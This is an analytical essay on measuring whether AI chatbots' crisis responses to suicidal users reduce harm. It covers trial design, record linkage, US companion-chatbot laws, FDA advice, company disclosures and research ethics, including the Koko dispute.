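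Codes can mislead if one response makes them easier to use. Suppose 500 people in each arm contact a crisis line. In the arm with a one-touch button, 450 use the button and arrive with a code. In the arm with a plain number, 400 dial 988 by hand and 100 arrive with a code. The button appears to produce four and a half times as many contacts, although both arms had the same number. Giving each arm its own number fixes this only if people are equally willing to call both numbers, and some may trust 988 more than a number they have never seen.

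The outreach trial SPOT is a useful model for tracking injuries and deaths. Simon and colleagues used health records for care inside the participating health systems, insurance claims for care elsewhere, and state death data. They enrolled only people insured through those systems, so that someone with no recorded injury had probably not been treated for one. A chatbot service can't make that inference, because a user with no hospital record may be well, may have moved abroad or may have signed up under a false name.

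SPOT counted injuries that doctors had labelled as deliberate, possible self-inflicted injuries, and other injuries or poisonings where the record of the same visit mentioned suicidal ideation. Earlier checks against full medical notes had supported these rules, but the health systems then changed their diagnostic codes, so the researchers had to plan new checks. A chatbot study that covers several countries would have to do the same checks in each one.

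### Linking records without sharing names and chats

No single organisation needs to see a person's name, chats and medical history together. A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, can make the link:

1. The chatbot service sends the third party each participant's name, date of birth and study number, but no event records.
2. The hospital system and death register send names, dates of birth and their own record numbers, but no diagnoses or causes of death.
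3. The third party matches the people, gives each a new random research number, and tells each organisation which research number belongs to which of its records.
4. The service sends its event records to a secure research computer, labelled only with research numbers. The hospitals and death register do the same with their outcomes.
5. Researchers analyse the combined data there and may take out only totals, with very small counts removed.
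6. The third party deletes the names and the matching list when the study ends.

The service never receives anyone's medical outcomes, but the third party still receives a list of people who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, which is sensitive in itself. The service can add many users who disclosed nothing to the list, so that the third party can't tell who was in crisis.

The organisations can also use a shared secret key to turn names and birth dates into codes before sending them, so that the third party compares codes instead of names. In the simplest version, "Katherine" and "Catherine" produce completely different codes, so the third party misses some matches it could have found by comparing the names themselves.

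### How many people the link loses

An earlier example called for 35,000 people per group to detect a 20% fall in hospital-treated self-harm, or 70,000 in all. A service would have to start with far more:

| Stage | Share remaining at this stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed suicidal thoughts and entered the trial | | 260,000 |
| Had given a real name and date of birth | 60% | 156,000 |
| Accepted linkage | 50% | 78,000 |
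| Could be found in a health system's membership list | 90% | 70,200 |

These percentages are invented, but the losses would multiply together whatever the real figures were. If only 30% accepted linkage, the trial would have to start with about 432,000 people.

Missing people distort the comparison more when the two groups lose different kinds of people. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people in each group harm themselves, so the responses are equally good. With the old response, 5,000 people agree to have their records linked, and 50 of them (1%) harm themselves. The new response irritates 1,000 people who would otherwise have agreed, so they refuse. Because 20 of those 1,000 harm themselves, the linked data contain 30 cases among 4,000 people (0.75%), and the new response seems to prevent a quarter of self-harm. The service can avoid this error by establishing whose records can be linked before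 it assigns anyone to a response.

False matches can make a reduction in injuries look smaller than it is. If the true counts are 100 injuries in one group and 80 in the other, and the third party wrongly adds 20 strangers' injuries to each, the measured reduction falls from 20% to about 17%.

Death records arrive late, partly because some deaths need an investigation. This does little harm in a trial that enrols its groups at the same time, because the delay affects them equally, but it can ruin a comparison of this year's users with last year's. If each year has 100 deaths, but the register has received 95 from last year and 70 from this year, the newer crisis response appears to have cut deaths by 26%. Researchers should allow the same waiting time for every participant before counting deaths.

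### What the laws require

No American state law described here requires a service to find out whether its crisis response reduces harm.

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). An AI companion must have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm, and it must refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The law has no section on reporting.

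The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The definition covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots.

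From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of referral notifications in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols. The office posts the data online. The report may include "only the information listed", so a company that wants to add the number of people referred has to publish it elsewhere.

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It doesn't define those methods or say when to use them, so a company might comply with a well-tested classifier or a questionnaire. The results do not go in the report, so the public would learn nothing from them about users' suicidal thoughts.

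Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, all requiring detection and referral. They say only Oregon's and Hawaii's laws refer even indirectly to clinical practice, but the phrase they quote from Hawaii's law also appears in California's.

Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect in January 2027, and both require a yearly public count of referrals. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) gives their wording. Oregon's law requires evidence-based methods of detecting risk, which is more useful than California's clause because a company can test a detector's sensitivity and specificity. Oregon's operators must also use clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot responds when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

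In September 2026, California added a second law, known as Adam's Law, for chatbots that allow children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, an operator that detects a credible and imminent threat must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. If it notifies a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

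That rule will help investigators study individual cases, but it won't preserve a good comparison group. If an operator gives a child a direct route to a crisis line, notifies no parent and never hears of any injury, the three-year rule does not seem to apply. Researchers would need to compare children like this with the ones who came to harm.

Adam's Law also requires independent audits, the first by 2029 for existing chatbots, though companies with under $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. Auditors must describe how the operator tested whether its safeguards work. They don't have to measure whether children were safer, so an operator could satisfy the auditors with good scores on simulated conversations.

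### What a yearly referral count can show

A count of referrals mixes together the number of users, the share who trigger a referral, and the number of referrals each of them gets. In this invented example, the same rise has four different causes:

| | Users | Share who trigger a referral | Referrals each | Yearly count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1% | 2 | 200,000 |
| More users | 15 million | 1% | 2 | 300,000 |
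| More distress | 10 million | 1.5% | 2 | 300,000 |
| Looser trigger | 10 million | 1.5%, a third of them false alarms | 2 | 300,000 |
| More repetition | 10 million | 1% | 3 | 300,000 |

Repeated referrals alone can outweigh every other difference between services' counts. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, a simulated user who kept refusing help would have received about 11 referrals from Gemini 3.7 Flash and one from Claude Opus 5.5. Companies may also count differently. Google could count Gemini's lasting crisis panel as one notification per conversation, while Anthropic could count Claude's banner each time it reappears. SB 243 doesn't specify which method to use or whether to count only users in California.

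The count can still help reveal a safeguard that isn't working. If a service with millions of users reported almost no referrals, or if its total fell by 90% with no loss of users, regulators would have good reason to ask why. But publishing the count could also lead a company that fears headlines about a large number to reduce it by making its classifier less sensitive.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 required counts of how often the operator detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The first count would have allowed a rough calculation of referrals per detected case. The second was a poor measure because it would not have distinguished a chatbot that asks "Are you thinking about suicide?", as clinicians recommend, from one that suggests suicide. The earlier version also required regular third-party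 audits. The final law requires neither the counts nor the audits.

Even for the simple count, operators will need logs that can tally referrals accurately, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out. Once those logs exist, adding a model version and a user number to each row takes little extra work.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software sold to treat or diagnose illness. In November 2025 it asked an advisory committee what evidence to require for mental health devices built on generative AI. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The chair excluded broadly available chatbots from the discussion, so the committee's advice does not apply directly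 to ChatGPT or Claude.

The committee considered a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members wanted trials that used a better comparison than a waiting list, excluded few people, and measured outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning. They also asked how often the device misses a real danger (its false-negative rate for safety events). They wanted the maker to watch for changes in performance after approval and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

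The committee was more cautious about a version sold without a prescription. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee agreed this version would need high-quality trials run by independent investigators over a substantial period.

This is sound advice for a general chatbot too. Its makers don't sell it as a treatment, but a missed crisis is equally dangerous. The advice on exclusions matters most, because so many depression trials have excluded people at risk of suicide.

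Speakers from outside the committee disagreed about whether regulators could keep up. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research non-profit, argued that evaluating a constantly changing system is nearly impossible. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, wanted developers to test continuously while the FDA audits their methods. His proposal is more practical, but it works only if auditors can see the raw counts as well as the developer's conclusions.

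### What companies publish now

OpenAI has published the most about real use, including the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning. Its figures on answer quality are mostly relative. In October 2025, it reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, based on 630 answers. In May 2026, it reported that safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. Without the starting rates, neither figure shows how many bad replies remain.

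OpenAI also scored its safety summaries, which averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Even with that average, a few summaries could still be seriously wrong, such as one that describes the plot of a user's novel as the user's own plan.

Anthropic's figures are easier to interpret because it gave the share of appropriate replies for each named model, though only in tests. Google described the design of Gemini's crisis panel. Slingshot, a far smaller company, published the most useful kind of result. Its audit of Ash gives the number of conversations at each stage, so outsiders can recalculate the failure rate and see which assumptions affect it. None of these disclosures includes the number of users who later harmed themselves.

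A better public report would give these figures for each version of the crisis response:

- the number of active users, and the estimated number at risk with its margin of error
- the number of at-risk conversations that clinicians checked, and how many had a poor reply
- the number of different people who saw a referral, and how many reached a counsellor
- the share of users who stopped talking after the response, compared with the previous version
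- for any trial, the number of people in each arm, the number linked to health records, and the self-harm and deaths among them

### Privacy, liability and access for outsiders

Independent researchers can answer most of the questions about attempts and deaths using only coded event records, which they can analyse on a secure computer without seeing a name or a message. Privacy is the best reason to refuse outsiders access, but it justifies withholding transcripts rather than blocking independent research. Users may have told a chatbot something they have told nobody else, and people could stop confiding if they thought strangers would read it.

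Liability is harder to deal with, because a company that carefully measures its failures creates evidence it could have to disclose to people who sue it. SB 243 lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation, and Adam's Law allows public prosecutors to seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to avoid measurement by preventing plaintiffs from using the results of a registered study as proof of fault, while still letting families use their own relative's conversations. The protection should depend on publishing the results by a fixed date, or companies could use it to hide bad results.

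Adam's Law requires operators to post a high-level summary of each audit but keeps the full report confidential, even if the attorney general obtains it. Operators can also stop auditors from copying material or taking notes. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with their auditors, but it prevents anyone else from checking the work.

Earlier drafts of the law would have created a process for qualified researchers to obtain anonymised, combined audit data for child safety studies, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law has no such process. Researchers could have used the data to compare companies, but not to determine whether a particular response prevented injuries.

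Industry groups objected to an earlier draft mainly because of the work involved. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the requirements overly prescriptive, and another group said they would cost startups too much. Cost is a fair objection for small companies, but a much weaker one for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Small companies have too few users to study suicide attempts anyway, but they could save event records in a common format and let researchers pool them.

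McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that companies are also trying to limit which products the rules cover. Exemptions would damage the data as well as the protections. If a popular assistant did not have to report, a fall in referrals elsewhere could simply mean that people in crisis had moved to it.

Some proposals for access carry almost no privacy risk. At the FDA meeting, two speakers from MIT asked the agency to require interfaces that let independent researchers test these systems with simulated patients. Researchers would be able to test replies faster and with less company control, but they couldn't use simulated patients to measure whether the replies help or harm real people.

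European law goes further in principle. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, or a company's measures to reduce those risks. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

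A study of crisis responses fits that purpose well, but the right covers a chatbot only if it belongs to a designated service, and it covers only data the company holds. A researcher could use it to obtain any event records the company had kept, but would still need outcome data from hospitals and death registers.

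## Ethical limits on studying people in crisis

Some useful comparisons would be unethical even with better records. The clearest test of whether crisis responses save lives would be to give one group of suicidal users a crisis response and another group nothing, which no ethics board should allow. Most comparisons a chatbot service needs are easier to defend.

### Which comparisons are acceptable

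Researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better. A clinician may strongly prefer one arm, as long as other well-informed clinicians disagree. Without that disagreement, researchers would knowingly give some participants worse treatment.

Experts often do not know which of two supportive replies is better, a condition called equipoise, so giving a user either reply does not withhold one known to be better. The clinicians who reviewed replies for DistressBench hardly agreed at all about which ones they would send, and it is unclear how often a chatbot should repeat a referral that a user has turned down.

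It would not be fair to test a crisis line number by withholding it from some people. Little evidence shows that the number prevents suicide attempts, and experts doubt how much it helps, but few would argue that people are safer without it. The law also rules out this comparison for many services, because New York and California require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

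The American trial SPOT compared outreach with no outreach. Simon and colleagues pointed out that people in the usual-care group would get the same treatment they would have had without the study. Many chatbot users have no specialist care, so their nearest equivalent to usual care is the crisis response the chatbot service already gives. Every arm of a trial should offer at least that response.

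*Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes a common compromise of monitoring risk and providing safety planning in both arms. This protects the comparison group but makes it harder to see what the new treatment adds. The trial in an earlier example needed about 11,500 people per arm to detect a fall in attempts from 3.0% to 2.4%. If extra care lowered the comparison group's risk to 2.7%, the trial would need about 43,000 per arm, exposing more people to any risks of taking part.

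### Whether someone in crisis can consent

Suicidal thoughts do not automatically make a person unable to consent. Everyone in the ResourceBot study had had such thoughts within the past week, and all gave informed consent. But someone writing to a chatbot during a crisis may be less able to weigh the study information, or may agree because they think help depends on it. NIMH advises researchers to consider whether a crisis has affected a person's capacity to consent, and to explain that joining a study will not protect anyone from future suicidal behaviour.

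A service could instead ask for consent at sign-up, when most people are calm. It could use a separate screen with two short questions, one on whether it may compare approved crisis responses and one on whether researchers may link the person's records. Users should be able to refuse without losing access to the chatbot. Accepting long terms of service is a poor substitute because hardly anyone reads them.

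Many people who consent early will do so without imagining that they could ever be suicidal. Reminding them some weeks after a crisis that they consented, and letting them withdraw, would help. Asking for consent also affects the result, because the trial would exclude people who refuse. They may be the most distrustful users, who may also react worst to a referral.

### SPOT's answer and the objections to it

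US rules let an ethics board waive consent for research that involves no more than minimal risk. SPOT needed such a waiver to randomly assign people before contacting them. Simon and colleagues argued that a trial limited to people who had already agreed to outreach could not show what happens when a health system offers outreach to everyone at risk.

People assigned to a programme then received a message describing the study, its possible harms and their right to refuse. The health systems used their privacy notices to tell all members, including the usual-care group, about research on health records. The researchers left out anyone who had asked not to receive research invitations.

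During the ethics review, some people questioned how a trial of suicidal patients could carry minimal risk. Simon and colleagues answered that the rules concern the risk a study adds, not the danger people are already in. Some found repeated invitations intrusive, while others thought the outreach was too weak for people at such risk. After consulting people who had been suicidal, the researchers decided to send up to three rounds of invitations.

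They accepted that a programme might harm some people, but replied that nobody had to take part. That reply looks weaker now that SPOT has found more self-harm among people offered skills training. If the offer itself discouraged people, the right to decline it did not protect them. The waiver was still defensible, because related treatments had looked helpful and a board can judge only the evidence available beforehand. A board considering a similar online programme today should be more hesitant to call the risk minimal.

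People can also object to being studied without their knowledge, even if nobody comes to harm. NIMH treats it as an open question whether researchers should seek consent only from people offered the treatment, leaving the comparison group unaware of the trial. A chatbot service could partly meet this objection by announcing its trials publicly and letting any user opt out. Waiving consent is easiest to justify when a trial compares two replies that clinicians would already be content to send, and much harder when it tests alerting a relative, which could irreversibly reveal a user's secret.

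### The dispute over Koko

A trial by the peer-support service Koko suggested that a brief exchange could increase the use of crisis services. In 2023, Koko faced public criticism over two later experiments.

In the first, Koko let users draft messages to one another with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and edit, send or reject each draft. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages, and that no ethics board approved it. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, then wrote on Twitter that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users.

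Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each message included a note saying a bot had helped write it. He also denied that Koko had paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge, according to Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*. According to *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he believed the test was exempt from informed consent requirements.

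The bioethicist Arthur Caplan says in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* that the test was highly unethical if users had not known about it or consented. If Morris's account is right, the charge of deception is mostly wrong. But users can't learn from a note about who wrote a message that the company is running an experiment, or what could go wrong. John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in digital care, told Gizmodo that companies should disclose more than usual when they test unproven technology on people seeking mental health support.

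The second dispute concerned the trial by Cohen and colleagues, in which Koko randomly gave 374 young adults in crisis either a hotline number or a one-minute exercise that also ended with hotline details. Participants consented by accepting Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which mentioned research.

The ethics board at Stony Brook University decided that the university's part of the study was not human subjects research. Koko had designed the study and collected the data, and the university's researchers only analysed records without names. Caplan condemned the study. Eric Perakslis, a data scientist at Duke University, objected that details such as age and gender could still identify people, and that the study did not protect users whom the exchange made worse. Morris replied that asking for further consent at that moment would have driven many people away from help, and that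 social media platforms do far less for such users.

Koko could have asked users for consent before a crisis, or sought outside review without asking them anything, though Morris has a point about timing. The board considered the analysis of the data, but no ethics board appears to have reviewed the decision to randomise people in crisis. The comparison is easier to defend than the handling of consent, because both groups received a way to reach a crisis line.

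### What the rules require of private companies

The main US rules on human research, called the Common Rule, cover studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. The FDA has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. A company that uses its own money to test a general chatbot usually falls outside both, so it can usually run the experiment without asking an ethics board. Consumer protection, privacy and chatbot laws still apply, so Gizmodo's reporter exaggerated in concluding that a company offering mental health support outside a medical setting can do basically whatever it wants to its customers.

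University researchers can sometimes avoid full review too. NIMH explains that the revised Common Rule exempts some studies that reuse private information, including information not yet collected when the study begins, if it is collected for clinical use. This exemption makes sense for a study of hospital records, which does not alter anyone's treatment, but it is a poor model for an experiment that changes what a suicidal person reads. Universities could close much of this gap in review by refusing to analyse a company's experiment unless an independent board had approved it before the first user entered.

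### What researchers owe someone in danger

A researcher who asks about suicidal intent may learn that a participant is in danger. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal how researchers should respond. For someone at "imminent risk", 72.2% of the experts wanted a response within 12 hours and 94.4% wanted one within 24. The same large majority thought the research team should contact high-risk participants directly.

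The panel agreed much less about the details. It reached no consensus on which answers indicate imminent risk, and only half of the panelists supported calling emergency services for a welfare check. Some warned that police visits can be dangerous, especially for people from racial minorities.

Practice has varied widely. Coppersmith cites a review in which 58% of 59 studies monitored answers and intervened, and describes this as a departure from the panel's advice. The review, *Practices for monitoring and responding to incoming data on self-injurious thoughts* (Bentley, Maimone and colleagues, 2021), gives slightly different figures. In it, 60.6% of studies monitored answers and 94.7% of those contacted participants, or about 57% of all studies.

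Calling this widespread neglect would be unfair. The review covers publications from 2007 to early 2021, so most of these researchers could not have seen the panel's advice, and older devices often could not send answers in time. Monitoring rose from 47.1% of studies before 2017 to 65.3% of later ones. Some teams still decide against it. *SIMON*, the protocol for a four-week study of suicidal ideation, rules out real-time responses partly because experts disagree about how to define acute risk and phones upload the data only over Wi-Fi.

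A chatbot service could not apply the panel's standard to everyone. If a million users a week needed a person to contact them, staff would have to reach about 143,000 people a day. A trial that surveyed 7,000 participants could meet the standard if the researchers hired enough clinicians before sending the first question.

### When protection changes the answers

Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, asked adults with recent suicidal thoughts to answer three phone surveys a day for 30 days. After a moderate or high rating, the team tried to call the participant within 12 hours. Of the 81 people who later recalled having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had understated or hidden them at least once. The most common reason for considering this was to avoid contact from the researchers. About half of those who considered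 it feared a welfare check, and about a third feared being forced into hospital.

These fears persisted even though the researchers had explained their procedures in detail. The researchers completed 78 check-ins with 33 people, and none led them to involve the police or arrange a hospital stay. Of the 43 participants who suggested improvements, three said that knowing the team would check in made them more comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts, but 23 said they would be fully comfortable only without certain safety procedures.

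The check-ins may also have altered what the study was measuring. When someone's suicidal thinking was higher than usual, their next score (on a scale from 4 to 20) was 0.27 points lower after a check-in than without one. This difference is small and may have another cause, because the researchers did not randomise the check-ins. Most participants who had a check-in believed it had reduced their suicidal thinking at least slightly.

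In a chatbot trial, such calls could create a benefit that disappears after launch. Suppose that each response leaves 1,000 people with serious suicidal intent, and that 10% of them will attempt suicide unless a researcher's call halves their risk. The only difference is that the new response makes people more open with the researchers:

| | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| People who report their intent and get a call | 400 | 600 |
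| Attempts among them (5%) | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts among everyone else (10%) | 60 | 40 |
| Total attempts | 80 | 70 |

The researchers' calls prevented ten attempts, but the new response appears to have prevented them. After the launch, nobody would call, and there would be 100 attempts with either response.

The earlier trial design, which surveys only a random tenth of each arm, limits this problem. Researchers can act on every dangerous answer in that tenth and use hospital records to compare attempts among the other nine tenths. Those records usually arrive months too late for anyone to intervene. Kleiman, a psychologist who helped lead the consensus panel, advises making sure participants understand what researchers will and won't do to protect them. He adds that, in his experience, people are much more likely to respond to a text than to a call.

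### The people whom trials leave out

More than half of the 469 depression trials described earlier excluded people at risk of suicide. Researchers often blame ethics boards, which NIMH says can be reluctant to approve studies that include such people for fear of causing harm. The evidence should partly reassure these boards. NIMH cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies that found no significant harm from asking about suicide, and a review of 14 of its own trials that supports keeping people with active suicidal thoughts in research. In another study, however, viewing suicide-related material lowered some participants' mood.

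Nineteen of the 21 experts on the consensus panel opposed excluding anyone from a trial solely because their risk was high. Exclusion leaves clinicians with the least evidence about the people who most need help. It also does little to protect those people from a chatbot, because they can keep using it outside the trial.

Consent is harder to handle with children and teenagers because researchers normally need a parent's permission as well as the young person's agreement, and asking during a crisis could reveal suicidal thoughts to a parent the teenager is afraid of. Bentley and colleagues found that 75% of adolescent studies monitored answers, compared with 54% of adult studies, and some contacted the parents first. They warn that this could give adolescents a particular reason to understate their thoughts.

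Leaving age unrecorded does not solve the problem of studying minors. A copy of the 2017 Koko trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah lists people under 18 as eligible. Jaroszewski and colleagues had no data on age, so nobody can tell how many children took part or whether the exchange affected them differently than adults. A chatbot service could test a response in adults first, then in teenagers whose parents gave permission when they linked their accounts, but the results might not apply to teenagers who hide their accounts from their parents.

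### Who can see the results and stop the trial

Doctors running a drug trial often review each suicide attempt to decide whether the drug caused it. Simon and colleagues rejected this approach because they expected several hundred attempts, and no single case could show whether an outreach programme was responsible. Instead, their statistician compared the groups and reported to an independent monitoring board, while the rest of the team saw no results.

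A chatbot trial needs a similar board, with at least one expert on managing suicide risk and a contract that lets the board halt the trial without the company's consent. The consensus panel disagreed about whether studies that only monitor people need such a board, but the case for one is much stronger when a trial changes what people in crisis read.

The board also needs to agree on stopping rules in advance. Suppose that two groups of equal size have recorded 100 attempts in total. If the old and new responses are equally good, the chance that 61 or more of the attempts would be in the new group is under 2%, so that result might be enough to stop for harm. To stop for benefit, the board might require a result with a chance of less than 1 in 1,000, which would take at least 66 attempts in the old group. Both limits would need to be stricter if the board checked repeatedly.

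SPOT had no rule for stopping early for benefit, partly because ending the trial would only have returned everyone to usual care. A chatbot company, however, could give every user the better response the next day, which is a good reason to allow early stopping when the evidence is overwhelming.

Company control is most dangerous after the trial ends, when the company can withhold poor results. Torous told Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished. A company should therefore register a trial before it starts, give independent researchers the full results, and have no power to delay publication.

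Researchers need to protect participants' privacy from legal demands as well as from hackers. Studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health automatically receive a Certificate of Confidentiality if they collect identifiable, sensitive information. The certificate generally prevents researchers from handing over that information in a lawsuit without the participant's consent. Researchers with only company funding have to apply for one, and should do so before they link anyone's chats to their medical records.

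### Testing a change or giving it to everyone

People who tell a chatbot that they want to die are looking for help, and many would be upset to learn that software had chosen their reply at random. A company might also misuse trials to find the response that keeps people talking longest or costs least. If a chatbot is giving out dangerous information, the company should fix it for everyone at once, because no expert doubts that this is better.

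Companies already change their crisis responses for everyone without asking for consent or knowing the effect on suicide attempts. Suppose that a million users disclose suicidal thoughts in a year, and an update that clinicians liked raises the share who attempt suicide from 1.0% to 1.2%. Giving the update to everyone would cause 2,000 more attempts, and the company might never find out. A trial with 35,000 people per arm would lead to 70 more attempts and have about a 72% chance of detecting the increase.

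When clinicians would accept either of two chatbot responses, a randomized trial is safer than sending everyone the same one. The company could already have sent either response to all users, and a trial can reveal whether one of them is a mistake.

The best remaining argument against experiments is that they could damage trust. Knorr and Ammerman's participants hid suicidal thoughts to avoid a phone call, and chatbot users might hide theirs to avoid becoming research subjects. Announcing trials could lead some users to do this, but if users learned of a secret trial from the news, they might stop confiding in other services too.
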